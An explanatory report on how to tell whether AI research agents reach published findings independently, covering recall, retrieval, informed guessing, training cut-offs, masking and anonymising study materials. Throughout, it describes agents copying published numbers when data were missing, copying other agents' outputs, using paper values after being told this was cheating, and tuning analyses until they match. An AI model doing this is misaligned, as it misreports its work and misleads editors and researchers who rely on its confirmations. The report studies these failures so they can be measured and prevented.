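# How to tell whether an AI research agent reached an expert's conclusion independently

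## What independence means and why a matching answer does not show it

An AI research agent is a language model that repeatedly runs code, reads files or searches the web, and examines the results until it reports a conclusion. Researchers now give such agents the data behind published studies and compare the agents' conclusions with those of the human experts. The two often agree. An agent reaches an expert's conclusion independently when it works the conclusion out from the evidence without relying on the expert's answer. A matching answer does not show that the agent confirmed the conclusion independently, because the agent often has access to the expert's answer, for instance in its training text.

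A journal checking a paper might give an agent the study's data, code and PDF. The treatment effect in the paper's main table is 0.18 (p = 0.03), but the supplied code, run unchanged, gives 0.12 (p = 0.08). The agent has been told to look for defensible analyses that fit the paper, so it swaps control variables and cuts the sample until it gets 0.18. It reports that number, and the editor marks the result as confirmed.

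Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, invented those figures to illustrate a risk, but they also measured something similar. Their benchmark has 221 tasks from 54 social-science papers. Ten of the tasks lack data or code, and the right response is to say that the number can't be computed. Without the paper's PDF, the coding agents Claude Code and Codex said so every time. With the PDF in the folder, Claude Code responded correctly in 63.3% of cases (19 of 30, from ten tasks run three times each) and Codex in 90%. When they failed, they tended to copy the number printed in the paper and report it as their result. Thirty answers per agent is a small sample. Claude Code's score over all 221 tasks rose slightly with the PDF, from 93.4% to 94.5%, so the overall score did not reveal the problem.

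### Four routes to the published answer

An agent can arrive at 0.18 by derivation, recall, retrieval or informed guessing. The editor hopes for derivation, in which the agent analyses the evidence supplied in the current run. Here, that means loading the data, fitting the regression and reading off the coefficient.

In recall, the model gives a conclusion that it stored during training. Whether it could have stored a given result depends partly on its training cut-off, the date after which its main training text contains little or nothing. Recall is easy to miss. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, that works out what individual components of other language models do, and compares its explanations with published ones. One task was to explain the components that the small model GPT-2 uses to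 pick the right name to finish a sentence about one person giving something to another. When the researchers asked Claude about these components without giving it any experiments, it listed them by position and gave the role of each. During the analysis, the agent had never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations did not use the original paper's terms.

Retrieval means finding the conclusion during the run, in a file or on the web. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, had agents rebuild the tables of 48 economics and political-science papers from the data and a description of the methods. In early versions of the set-up, the agents could see the results and often just copied them. An agent can also retrieve a conclusion from another agent. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, ran many agents on one financial dataset.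 In trial runs where the agents were not isolated from each other, some found and copied other agents' output.

An agent that makes an informed guess reaches the published answer from general knowledge, or by ruling out the alternatives, without using the evidence. It doesn't need to remember the study or have a copy of it. Some questions are easy to guess. In the tables that Kohler and colleagues used, always guessing "positive" gets the sign of a coefficient right 68% of the time, so the agents' scores of 75% to 91% are less impressive than they would be against a 50% baseline. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, gave agents 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell biology, each with a dataset that settles the answer. Agents built on Claude models answered 95% correctly with the data and 83% without it. The 83% must come from some mixture of recall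 and guessing, but the score alone can't show how much came from each.

The routes also mix within a run. The agent that tinkered with its analysis until it got 0.18 did get that number from a regression on real data, but it relied on the paper to decide when to stop. The transcript, the full record of a run (written reasoning, commands, files opened, searches, and outputs), would show the tinkering. But it might not show that a model remembered the answer and chose the analysis that agreed with it.

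All of this concerns reproduction, which means reaching a published result again from the same data, with or without the original code. Replication means testing whether the finding holds in newly collected data. Copying is easier to spot in a replication, because new data carry new sampling error and the correct estimate will usually differ from the published one. If the published estimate is 0.18, an agent that returns exactly 0.18 from a new sample deserves more suspicion than one that returns 0.15. In a reproduction, the correct answer is the published number, so a match does not show whether the agent copied it.

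### Exposure, reliance and dependence on the evidence

Discussions of this problem often conflate three questions that have different answers: whether the agent had access to the published answer (exposure), whether it used that answer (reliance), and whether its conclusion would have been different if the evidence had been different.

An agent can see a published result and show little sign of relying on it. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, had the model Claude Opus 4.7 reanalyse 180 published studies. The agent received each full paper, including the results, and was told to compute every statistic from the data and copy nothing. Among the 169 studies that gave a usable estimate, it landed within 0.05 of the published effect (in Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations) in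 only 24%. An agent that was copying would have done far better. The rate fell only to 22% when the agent received the abstract instead of the full paper. The agent also matched the published effect more often when it had the original data than when it had data from a later replication, whereas copying would have worked equally well with either.

Another result from the same study is less reassuring. Human analysts had also reanalyzed 82 of the papers, and the agent's estimates correlated at 0.46 with the published effects but only at 0.11 with the human analysts' estimates. Holtdirk and colleagues suggest that the agent may have followed the paper more closely, while the humans were free to choose their own analyses. They also point out that exposure during training could help a model understand the task or write suitable code even if it can't recall the effect size. Searching for copied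 numbers would not detect this weaker form of reliance.

Haklay and colleagues tested whether their agent relied on its experimental results. The agent knew the published account of the GPT-2 components and could have answered from memory, so they mixed random noise into the results it received. Its accuracy fell sharply once noise made up more than about 70% of the mixture, which shows that it was using the experiments at least in part. At lower noise levels accuracy hardly changed, which could mean that the agent was filling gaps from memory or that it could still read the pattern through the noise.

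In the reverse case, the agent's conclusion doesn't depend on the evidence, and the agent need not have seen the study. Zhang and Li asked an agent which gene identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, after deleting that gene, PECAM1, from the dataset. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing but answered PECAM1 anyway, as "the only option left", and the benchmark marked it correct. Across their 18 questions, the Claude agents' ordinary score was 95%, but they were both right on the original data and responsive when the researchers removed or reversed the evidence only 41% of the time.

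An agent can also rely on the published answer and still base its conclusion on the evidence. Suppose it computes 0.09, sees 0.18 in the paper, rechecks its code, and discovers that it had accidentally dropped half the sample. It has used the published answer, but it might still have reported a discrepancy if its code had been sound. A careful human analyst would probably have worked the same way. Whether the agent saw the answer is therefore a poor guide to what it would have concluded from other data. A single run cannot settle that question, because it concerns runs that did not take place.

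### What agreement is worth as evidence

Suppose the expert's result is in doubt and someone cites the agent's agreement as evidence for it. In Bayesian terms, the strength of that evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the agent would agree if the expert is right, divided by the probability that it would agree if the expert is wrong. If the ratio is 1, the agreement is not evidence for or against the result.

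The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, used this ratio to ask how much a second expert's opinion adds to a first one's. A blind follower's agreement adds nothing, because he agrees whether or not the first expert is right. Goldman points out that a partial follower can also add nothing. Someone who goes along with the first expert only 40% of the time adds nothing if that rate is the same whether the first expert is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

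An agent that sometimes copies sits between a reflector and an honest second opinion. Let it copy the expert's answer with probability c. When it doesn't copy, let it match the expert with probability h if the expert is right and f if the expert is wrong. A copied answer always matches, so the ratio is

(c + (1 − c)h) / (c + (1 − c)f).

Take h = 0.8 and f = 0.2, a decent but fallible analyst.

When c = 0, the agent never copies and the ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Agreement is four times as likely if the expert is right as if the expert is wrong, so a reader who began at even odds should become 80% confident in the result.

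With c = 0.5, the agent copies half the time. It matches an expert who is right with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 and one who is wrong with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, so the ratio is 1.5. A match raises the same reader's confidence that the expert is right to only 60%, and most of the evidence is lost even though half the runs involve no copying.

With c = 0.9, the two probabilities are 0.98 and 0.92, and their ratio is about 1.07. The reader's estimate rises from 50% to a little under 52%, a negligible change.

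A mismatch, unlike a match, can only come from an honest run, because a copying agent never disagrees with the expert. Its ratio is therefore (1 − h) / (1 − f) = 0.2 / 0.8, or one quarter, for every value of c below 1. An agent that copies nine times in ten produces fewer mismatches than one that never copies, but each mismatch counts just as much against the expert.

The formula uses Goldman's assumption that copying is equally likely whether the expert is right or wrong. But an agent may be more likely to copy a right answer than a wrong one, which makes its agreement stronger evidence. Goldman allows that a second opinion may depend on the first and still count, if the second person examines the first one's reasons and would have rejected bad ones. Suppose the agent reads the paper, looks for flaws in the argument, and adopts the answer half the time when it is right but only a fifth of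 the time when it is wrong. The ratio is then 0.9 / 0.36 = 2.5, compared with 1.5 for the agent that copies half the time regardless.

Philosophers dispute how widely Goldman's principle applies. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, holds that it is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. *Value of independence between experts* makes a related point about a later proof. Statistical independence alone does not make a group of experts more reliable, so the proof needs a further claim about how they reason. For this report, both objections affect only which values to put into the formula. Anyone who thinks an agent is more likely to copy the expert when the expert is right should use a higher c for that case than for the case where the expert is wrong, and explain why.

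### Shared assumptions without copying

The chance that an agent working honestly makes the expert's mistake, f, deserves as much attention as c. An agent that learned statistics and economics from the expert's own literature may well make that mistake. If f rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and h stays at 0.8, the ratio for an agent that never copies drops from 4 to 1.33, which is lower than the ratio for the agent that copied half the time.

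Gao and Xiao's experiment shows how this could happen. They gave 150 Claude agents ten years of trading data for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and asked them to test six hypotheses, a task modelled on an earlier study with 164 human research teams. Some choices of method decided the answer. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found it growing by 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found it shrinking by 4.6%. An agent that prefers the same measures as the expert will therefore tend to reach the same conclusion without having seen it. The agents' choices were fairly uniform: all 150 fitted a trend line by ordinary least squares, and none used the relative-change method that 58% of the human teams had chosen. Gao and Xiao note that asking the agents for an average change per year may explain part of this uniformity.

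Adding more agents does not obviously help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models' answers on two sets of benchmark results. It reports that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time in one set and 42% in the other, about double the baseline rates or more, and that more accurate models made more similar errors. Using a second model from another company is only a partial remedy. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes an exploratory test on 46 hard science questions in which all four models got the same six questions wrong, and models from different companies shared some of their confident errors. Both papers compare models with each other, so they don't give a value of f for a model and a human expert, but they make it hard to assume that f is small. Goldman raised the same worry about people, because those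 in one field who never influence each other directly have very often learned from the same third person.

### When independence matters

Independence does not matter when an analyst only needs a correct effect size for a calculation and other people have already reproduced the paper's results. Retrieving the published number is then better than deriving it again, because a new derivation would add noise without any benefit. When Kohler and colleagues reran the same agents on the same papers, between 25% and 32% of the coefficients they could compare across runs differed by more than 1.96 of the original standard errors.

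It matters a great deal to someone seeking a second opinion, because the opinion's value depends entirely on the ratio above, and copying and shared assumptions both lower that ratio.

An audit is a slightly different case because the auditor's job is to object when something is wrong. Alizadeh and colleagues argue that an agent which always produces an answer, even when the data are missing, can't do that job. Having seen the paper doesn't by itself disqualify an agent, since human auditors read it too. Holtdirk and colleagues propose that journals use agents as a first screen and leave the judgment to experts. The arithmetic of disagreement gives this proposal some support, since the screen's objections are worth following up even if its approval is weak evidence.

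Independence also matters for measuring ability. A laboratory or funder reading a benchmark score usually wants to know how the agent would handle a dataset nobody has analysed, where there is no existing answer to recall or retrieve. A score of 95% is weak evidence of this if the agent gets 83% without the data. Prior knowledge is not a fault, since a biologist who had never heard of PECAM1 would be worse at the job. Zhang and Li therefore don't penalise an agent for what it knows, and require only that its answer still respond to the data it is given.

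## Choosing analyses published after the model was trained

A model cannot recall a result that did not exist when its training ended. The most direct protection against recall is therefore to test the agent on an analysis that appeared after the model's training cut-off. To find out how far recall explains an agent's scores in general, a tester can also compare its results on older and newer analyses:

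1. Establish the model's cut-off.
2. Date each analysis by the first preprint, talk or dataset release that made its result public.
3. Match the older and newer analyses on difficulty.
4. Run the same agent on both sets, with the same instructions and no web access, and compare the scores.

If recall was helping with the older analyses, the agent should do worse on the newer ones. The comparison can't detect informed guessing, because an agent can guess the answer to a new question as easily as to an old one.

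### Finding the cut-off

Developers usually state a cut-off for each model, but two research teams can still give different dates. Alizadeh and colleagues put the cut-off at April 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and May 2024 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Kohler and colleagues tested the same two models and, citing the developers' documentation, gave August 2025 for both. The choice of date matters most for Codex. Of the 54 papers in SocSci-Repro-Bench, Alizadeh and colleagues' benchmark, 23 appeared after May 2024 but only six after August 2025, so whether the other 17 count as published after the cut-off depends on which date is used.

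A model may have learned from material newer than its agreed cutoff date, because developers train it further on example answers and practice tasks after the main training. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a paper about testing search agents on recent facts, notes that major news events can enter a model this way within days. Companies also change the model behind a product without renaming the product. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex with their default models in *FIRE-Bench*, and point out that those defaults may change. A tester should record the exact model version and the date of each run.

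A tester can check a model's stated cut-off by testing it on events from before and after that date. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Language Model from 1913* for models trained only on historical text, using 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025. They gave each model a description of each event with its year and measured how improbable the words were according to the model. For the historical models, the descriptions became harder to predict from around the cut-off onwards, while Llama 3.1, a modern model, showed no such rise. They also asked the models to explain each event and say when it happened. For a current model, a tester would use events from each month around the stated cut-off. Measuring improbability requires the model's word probabilities, which companies often withhold, but asking about the events works with any model.

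Neither method can prove that a particular paper was missing from the training text. That text may contain almost none of a month's news and still include a working paper from that month. It seems safest to use only analyses published at least a few months after the latest cutoff date that anyone gives for the model.

### Dating the analysis

Journal articles are often published long after their results become public. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025), a paper about before-and-after comparisons, came out as a preprint in September 2025 and as a conference paper in July 2026. A model with a cut-off between those dates could have been trained on the preprint, but a tester who checked only the conference date would class the paper as new. In economics the gap can be several years. Alizadeh and colleagues classed papers by official publication date and say that preprint dates gave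 a similar pattern, but they don't report the figures.

A result can also be older than the first draft of the paper. Another team may have published the same pattern from the same dataset, or the main finding may follow from things people already knew. *LiveBrowseComp* describes a useful check. Each of its questions had to depend on a fact from the previous 90 days, so reviewers looked for an older page that could replace each recent page in the chain of evidence. If they could replace all the recent pages, they threw the question out. Someone choosing a paper for an agent could check its main result the same way.

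### What the comparisons found

Alizadeh and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy between papers from before and after the models' training cut-offs. Claude Code answered 93.3% of tasks correctly on the earlier papers and 96.2% on the later ones, while Codex scored 62.9% and 62.5%. This is some evidence that recall wasn't inflating the scores. But the agents in this benchmark can run the study's original code to get the published number, so remembering it would rarely raise their scores. An agent that remembered the result, ran the code and stopped checking once the two matched would get the same score as one that remembered nothing.

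Kohler and colleagues set a harder task, in which agents must write the analysis from a description of the methods. They compared the agents' grades on five papers that the *Economic Journal* published before August 2025 with their grades on five published afterwards. The difference was not statistically significant for either Claude Code or Codex, and the average grades were slightly higher on the newer papers. Kohler and colleagues add that a remembered result would be hard to exploit, because the agent would have to write code that computes it. This is a good argument against simple copying, but it's less convincing against an agent that remembers a result of 0.18 and uses it to choose between two defensible regressions.

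They also warn that the sample is small and that the comparison doesn't rule out leakage in later training.

Neither team matched the papers on difficulty. Wang and colleagues did. Their benchmark, FIRE-Bench, gives an agent a research question from a machine-learning paper, withholds the paper's experimental design and conclusion, and leaves the agent to plan and run its own experiments. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of the agent's claims that match the paper's with the share of the paper's claims that the agent found. They rated each of 30 tasks from 1 to 3 on three questions: how many stages the experiment needs, how carefully it must control for other explanations, and how complex the analysis is. They made these ratings without using the agents' scores. The results for OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, running GPT-5 were:

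| Difficulty | Mean F1 before cut-off | Mean F1 after cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 62.3 (6 tasks) | 61.6 (1 task) |
| Medium | 44.5 (7 tasks) | 23.1 (6 tasks) |
| Hard | 22.6 (5 tasks) | 31.0 (5 tasks) |

The average is about 44 over all the older tasks and about 30 over all the newer ones, a fall of almost 15 points. About half of that fall comes from the choice of tasks, because a third of the older tasks are easy, compared with one in twelve of the newer ones. If the older tasks had the same mix of difficulty as the newer ones, their average would be about 37. Without the difficulty ratings, the whole fall would look like clear evidence of recall.

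The remaining seven points come from the medium tasks, where the score nearly halved. If the reported spreads are standard deviations across tasks, that drop is about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The model o4-mini scored higher on medium and hard tasks from after the cut-off, and lower only on easy ones. Wang and colleagues found no strong sign of contamination, but say that this does not prove its absence. Each group had between one and eight tasks, so a stronger conclusion would be hard to support.

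### Using a second model as the control

Difficulty ratings are partly a matter of judgment, but we can rely on them less by comparing models with different training cut-offs. Each model's scores should drop on problems published after its own cut-off if memory is responsible, whereas all the models' scores should drop from the same date if newer problems are simply harder.

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) reports a test of this kind on LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,055 programming problems with known release dates. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each showed a break at its own cut-off (p = 0.023 and p = 0.017) but no significant break at the mismatched dates. This also confirms that a before-and-after comparison can detect contamination when other evidence indicates contamination is present.

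A tester could also compare two models with different training cut-offs. A paper published between the cut-offs is new to the earlier model but may be in the later model's training data. The tester would measure the performance gap between the models on papers published before both cut-offs, then check whether it changes on papers published between them. A general difference in ability would affect both sets, so a change in the gap would suggest that the later model's training data included some of the newer papers.

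A test for contamination can miss it if the test averages scores over all problems from a given year onwards. *InteractBench* (2026) plotted this average for programming problems, moving the starting year forward each time. The curves for six model configurations, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, changed gradually. This is weak evidence against contamination, because even if memory had helped equally with every problem from before the training cut-off, the average would have fallen gradually as those problems dropped out of it, then levelled off at the cut-off.

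### How many analyses the comparison needs

Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of older papers, partly through recall, and on only 70% of newer ones. For an 80% chance of detecting this fall at the 5% significance level, the number of papers needed on each side is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.7)² ≈ 59.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, and the second bracket from the random variation in each set. Smaller effects need far more papers. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes nearly 200 papers in each set.

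With five papers in each set, scored as pass or fail, the usual exact test gives a significant result only if the numbers of passes differ by at least four. An agent whose true pass rates were 90% and 70% would produce such a result about 2% of the time. Kohler and colleagues compared average grades, which carry more information than pass or fail scores, but five papers per set is still very few.

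SocSci-Repro-Bench has 221 tasks, but only eight of its 54 papers appeared after April 2025, the cut-off that Alizadeh and colleagues used for Claude. Comparing these eight papers with the other 46 gives roughly a one in five chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 70%.

Tasks from the same paper tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent tasks. The benchmark has about four tasks per paper, so eight papers would supply about 33. If the correlation between tasks from the same paper is 0.5, each group of four is equivalent to 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 1.6 independent tasks, and the 33 are equivalent to about 13.

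The likelihood ratio shows how strongly a result of "no significant difference" counts against recall. In a study with 59 papers a side, this result occurs 95% of the time if there is no fall and 20% of the time if there is a 20-point fall, so the ratio is 0.95 / 0.20, or nearly 5. In the pass-or-fail study with five papers a side, it occurs almost always if there is no fall and 98% of the time if there is a 20-point fall. The ratio is about 1.02, so the result is very weak evidence against recall.

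An equivalence test is more useful because it checks whether the data are good enough to rule out a fall that would matter. Before the runs, the tester decides how large a fall would matter, say 10 points. After them, the tester calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the two sets. If the whole interval lies within 10 points of zero, the test supports the claim that the scores are about the same. With five papers and four successes in each set, the interval runs from about −42 to +42 points. With 59 papers in each set and a success rate of 90% in both, it runs from about −9 to +9, which is just narrow enough.

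The two scores will usually differ by chance. If the tester is only checking for a fall, and the true rate is 90% in both sets, they need about 112 papers in each set for an 80% chance of ruling out a 10-point fall. No published comparison of research agents uses close to that many papers. For now, before-and-after comparisons of agents are mostly useful for detecting very large effects.

### When contamination leaves no fall

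More papers would not solve every problem. In *Test of Time*, Zhang and colleagues found that whether scores fall after the cut-off depends on how the questions were written.

o4-mini wrote 1,643 multi-step questions from the theorems in 20,277 mathematics and physics preprints, which covered a period of 26 months. Eight models answered the questions. On average, they scored 2.19 points higher on questions from preprints published after the training cut-off, a statistically significant difference (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 3.78).

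They then blanked out important terms in the abstracts of 400 of the papers and asked the models to fill them in. The scores of all three models they tested fell after the cut-off, by 0.7, 2.3 and 1.5 points. On an earlier collection of mathematics papers, the scores of three other models fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points. These falls are small, and the 0.7-point fall is close to zero, but they go in the opposite direction from the results on the generated questions.

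Rewording also changed the result on LiveCodeBench, where GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer showed a clear fall after o4-mini reworded 400 of the problems so that the same solutions still worked. The effect was less consistent on questions about news events from Wikipedia. Rewording turned a small fall for GPT-4 into a rise, but only reduced GPT-4o-mini's fall from 7.6 points to 5.0.

Zhang and colleagues then studied OLMo 2, a model whose training data are public, using 40 papers they knew were in those data. They used influence functions, which estimate how much each training document contributed to an answer. The source paper was the most influential of 10,000 sampled documents 77.5% of the time for fill-in-the-blank questions, but only 17.5% of the time for generated questions about the same papers. Some of this difference may arise because a fill-in-the-blank question repeats the abstract's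 wording, and 40 papers is a small sample.

A flat score doesn't show that the model never saw the papers, as Zhang and colleagues say. It could still mean that the model isn't relying on its memory of them. If rewording a question stops the model from benefiting from what it read, the score on the reworded question is a better measure of ability. But the model may be benefiting from memory while something else cancels out the effect on the score. Zhang and colleagues suggest that recent preprints may contain more trivial results, which would make the newer questions easier and could hide a fall in the score.

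Research tasks vary in the same way. "Report the coefficient in the paper's main table" is close to a fill-in-the-blank question, while "find out whether the policy raised wages" is closer to a reworded one. A tester could give the model both kinds of question about the same papers. If the model scores lower on papers published after the cut-off, but only on the fill-in-the-blank questions, it has probably read the older papers, but its memory of them is not helping much with the research task.

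### Web access cancels the protection

A paper published after the model was trained is usually on the web, where an agent could find it. Alizadeh and colleagues therefore disabled web search. Kohler and colleagues forbade their agents to retrieve the original papers and audited the runs. Wang and colleagues relied on instructions, and they inspected the transcripts and found no agent that had looked up the source paper.

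*LiveBrowseComp* gives an idea of how much recent information an agent can find by searching. Human annotators wrote its 335 questions, each of which depends on at least one fact from the 90 days before the benchmark was built. The facts cover subjects such as films, sports matches, earthquakes and software vulnerabilities, and the selection process excluded widely reported events. Every model answered fewer than 2% of the questions correctly without tools, but scores ranged from 28.0% to 43.2% with search. A recent publication date therefore offers little protection in a test of independent analysis if the agent can search.

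Obscurity seems to matter as well as recency. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) describes a similar benchmark of 800 questions that agents generate from fresh web pages. Claude Opus 4.8 still answered 9.0% of them without tools. The two benchmarks tested different models, so the gap in scores may have other causes, but models can clearly guess the answers to some new questions.

*LiveBrowseComp* also includes a difficulty check of the kind that the comparisons of research agents lack. People solved 31% of its questions and 30% of those in BrowseComp, an older benchmark of the same type, and took similar amounts of time. With search, the models scored between 51% and 77% on BrowseComp, far above their scores on the new questions. Since people found the two sets equally hard, prior knowledge is a likely reason the models did better on the old one. Without tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp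 questions correctly in at least one of four attempts.

Agents can also combine recall with search on the old questions. In a version of BrowseComp with a fixed library of documents, more than half of the agents' search queries started from ideas that first appeared in the model's own reasoning. When the researchers removed the documents that supported the right answers, the average success rate over four attempts was 6.2%, compared with 26.1% for the same models without search. The agents had apparently been using search to confirm what they already suspected, and dropped correct answers when they couldn't confirm them. Transcripts of such runs would contain many searches and sources, even where the answer came from memory.

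### Restricting the model to older text

The reverse approach is to keep the old analysis and use a model trained only on text written before it. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, a news report from February 2026, says that Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, proposed training an AI system only on knowledge from up to 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis meant this as a test for artificial general intelligence, but it also tests independent discovery, because the system's answer can be checked against a known theory that should not have been in its training data.

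Several groups have trained models only on text from before a set date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models trained on Polish text from before 1918, lists a number of them. ChronoGPT, built for economic forecasting, has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024. In principle, a tester could give the 2015 version a dataset behind a 2018 paper. Ranke-4B has versions with cut-offs between 1913 and 1946. Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from 1700 to 1913.

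Keeping later text out of the training data is difficult. Scanned books carry library stamps, catalogue entries and notes that modern librarians added. One model of nineteenth-century London English sometimes produces the phrase "Digitized by Google". Talkie-1930, a larger model with a 1930 cut-off, correctly names the US president in 1936. TypewriterLM produced information about the 1964 Civil Rights Act, which Luo and colleagues traced to how library records date journals and other serials. A record may give only the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s can pass a filter with a 1913 cut-off.

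Teaching the model to answer questions can also leak later knowledge. Developers normally use examples written by people or modern models, and these bring in modern ideas and vocabulary. Luo and colleagues instead took their example answers from the historical sources, allowing only words from the source passage plus a short list of function words such as "the". But a modern model, Claude Opus, still wrote the first 1,000 questions to go with those answers, and human reviewers checked them for later knowledge.

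The measured leakage is small. Luo and colleagues tested the historical models on 1,744 questions about past events, and no model gave a fully correct account of more than 0.1% of the events after its cut-off. Under a looser standard that did not require the right year, the highest figure was 0.9%. But the models also did poorly on events before their cut-offs. The best version of TypewriterLM gave fully correct accounts of only 6.2% of events before 1914, and Talkie-1930 did so for 34.5% of events in its own period. A model that can't recall most of its training data may have been trained on many later texts without the test detecting it.

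The bigger obstacle for now is the models' limited ability. TypewriterLM scored 27.9% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions on which guessing gets about 25%. Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model, scored 51.6%. Developers can't close this gap just by collecting more text, because the amount that survives from before 1913 is limited. If a model like TypewriterLM failed to find general relativity, the failure wouldn't show whether the evidence of 1911 was sufficient. If a much better model succeeded, the first thing to check would be the journals in its training text, because a physics journal that began in 1890 could pass the date filter with its volumes from the 1920s included.

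## Removing the published answer and measuring what the model still knows

Most of the analyses a tester might use were published before the model's training cut-off, so its training data may describe them. Before the run, the tester can remove the published answer from the materials so that the agent can't copy it from a file. The tester can also question the model separately to find out how much of the answer it could give without doing the analysis.

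### Masking the results

An agent that only has to run the study's original code doesn't need the paper, but to write its own code it needs the methods, which are usually in the same document as the results.

Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built *ReplicationBench* from 20 astrophysics papers, keeping the manuscripts but masking the answers to its 111 tasks. A language model, given the tasks and correct answers, copied out each manuscript in paragraph-sized pieces and replaced those values with placeholders. The researchers then had a model search the masked text for any values that had been missed, and they also removed the figures. The whole process cost less than five dollars a paper.

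Kohler and colleagues withheld the paper from the agent. A model read it and described the data, the filters and the specification behind each table, leaving out all results. The agent received this description and the original tables, with the row and column labels kept and the cells blanked. Kohler and colleagues checked the table descriptions for numerals. A tester who copies this method should also look for results stated in words, such as "the effect is larger for women", which a search for numerals would miss.

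Ye and colleagues repeated their evaluation without masking the numbers, to see what masking achieves. They had told the agents that falling back on the paper's values was cheating, but some did it anyway, often after several failed attempts. Ye and colleagues write that certain agents gained 15 to 20 points or more, but the scores they list show a gain of that size only for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which went from 19% to 46%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini gained between 7 and 9 points, while GPT-5 and two newer Claude models lost 2 or 3. The unmasked scores come from a single run, so the smaller changes may be noise. If agents copy mainly when they are stuck, a trial on easy tasks will tend to miss the copying.

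Masking can make it harder for an agent to resolve ambiguities in a paper, as an example from Kohler and colleagues shows. One paper doesn't explain how its dataset codes political parties. One agent correctly assumed that the code for Democrats was 200, while Claude Code assumed 100 and got a worse grade for the table. If Claude Code had been able to see the published table, it could have tried both codes and kept the one that matched. A human might well do the same, but the match would then be much weaker evidence that the table is right. It seems better to give the agent the dataset's codebook, which supplies the missing context without revealing the result.

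### Removing names and titles

Even after masking, a title can prompt the model to recall a result it saw in training. Alizadeh and colleagues therefore removed identifying details from each study in SocSci-Repro-Bench. Three research assistants removed titles, authors' names and statements of the research goals from the 54 folders of data and code, including from scripts, bibliography files and folder names. They also deleted saved results and preregistration documents. The researchers then gave Claude Code the original papers and had it search the folders for any remaining identifying details. It found some that the assistants had missed, including authors' names in directory paths, links to personal repositories and identifiers in file names, and the researchers edited these by hand.

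Alizadeh and colleagues measured the effect of anonymity on a different set of papers, the 28 social-science papers in CORE-Bench. In this older benchmark, agents run a study's code and answer questions about the output. With titles and names in place, Claude Code and Codex both answered all 54 questions correctly. After the researchers removed these details, Claude Code scored 88.9% and Codex 76.5%. They conclude that a test with identifiable materials measures a mix of retrieving answers and reproducing them.

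The agents may have done worse after anonymising because they no longer recognised the studies, but anonymising also removes context that might help them do the work. The share of tasks on which Codex couldn't get the code to produce a result rose from zero to 16.7%, which accounts for most of its 23.5-point fall. Perhaps the same code had failed before anonymising and Codex had supplied the result from memory. But the titles and descriptions might also have helped it work out how to run the code, or the editing might have broken something. Claude Code's failure rate rose only to 1.2%, so most of its fall came from wrong answers, and lost context could explain some of those too.

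There is some evidence that context helps in this way. When Codex received the papers for SocSci-Repro-Bench, its failure rate fell from 17.8% to 12.2%. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that Codex may have used them to work out the file structure and the order in which to run the scripts.

A tester can separate recall from lost context by adding a third version of the materials that stays anonymous but includes a neutral description of the variables and the order of the scripts. If the score recovers, the agent was missing context. If it recovers only when the tester restores the title, recall is the more likely explanation. Someone should also run the anonymised code by hand to check that it still works.

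Anonymising a study's files does little to prevent informed guessing, because an agent that can work out the research question can often guess the answer without knowing which study it came from. Alizadeh and colleagues asked Claude Code and Codex to work out the research questions from anonymised files. Claude Code's questions matched 73.5% of the real ones, and Codex's matched 70.0%.

### Supplying the paper and asking for agreement

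The instructions can also push an agent towards the published answer. On the ten tasks that lacked data or code, supplying the paper alone had cut the rate of correct responses from 100% to 63.3% for Claude Code and to 90% for Codex. Alizadeh and colleagues then added a prompt that told the agents to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and pick the results closest to the paper's. With this prompt, Claude Code responded correctly 70% of the time and Codex 60%.

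The prompted runs are fairly compared with those in which the agents had the paper but not the prompt. The prompt made Codex much worse at admitting that it couldn't compute the number. Claude Code gave 19 correct responses out of 30 without the prompt and 21 with it, which is no clear change.

Over all 221 tasks, however, the prompt raised Codex's accuracy from 65.4% to 74.1%, and its failure rate dropped from 12.2% to 0.5%. Under pressure to match the paper, Codex seems to have persisted with code it would otherwise have abandoned, and to have filled more gaps with the paper's numbers. A tester who looked only at overall accuracy would think the prompt was an improvement.

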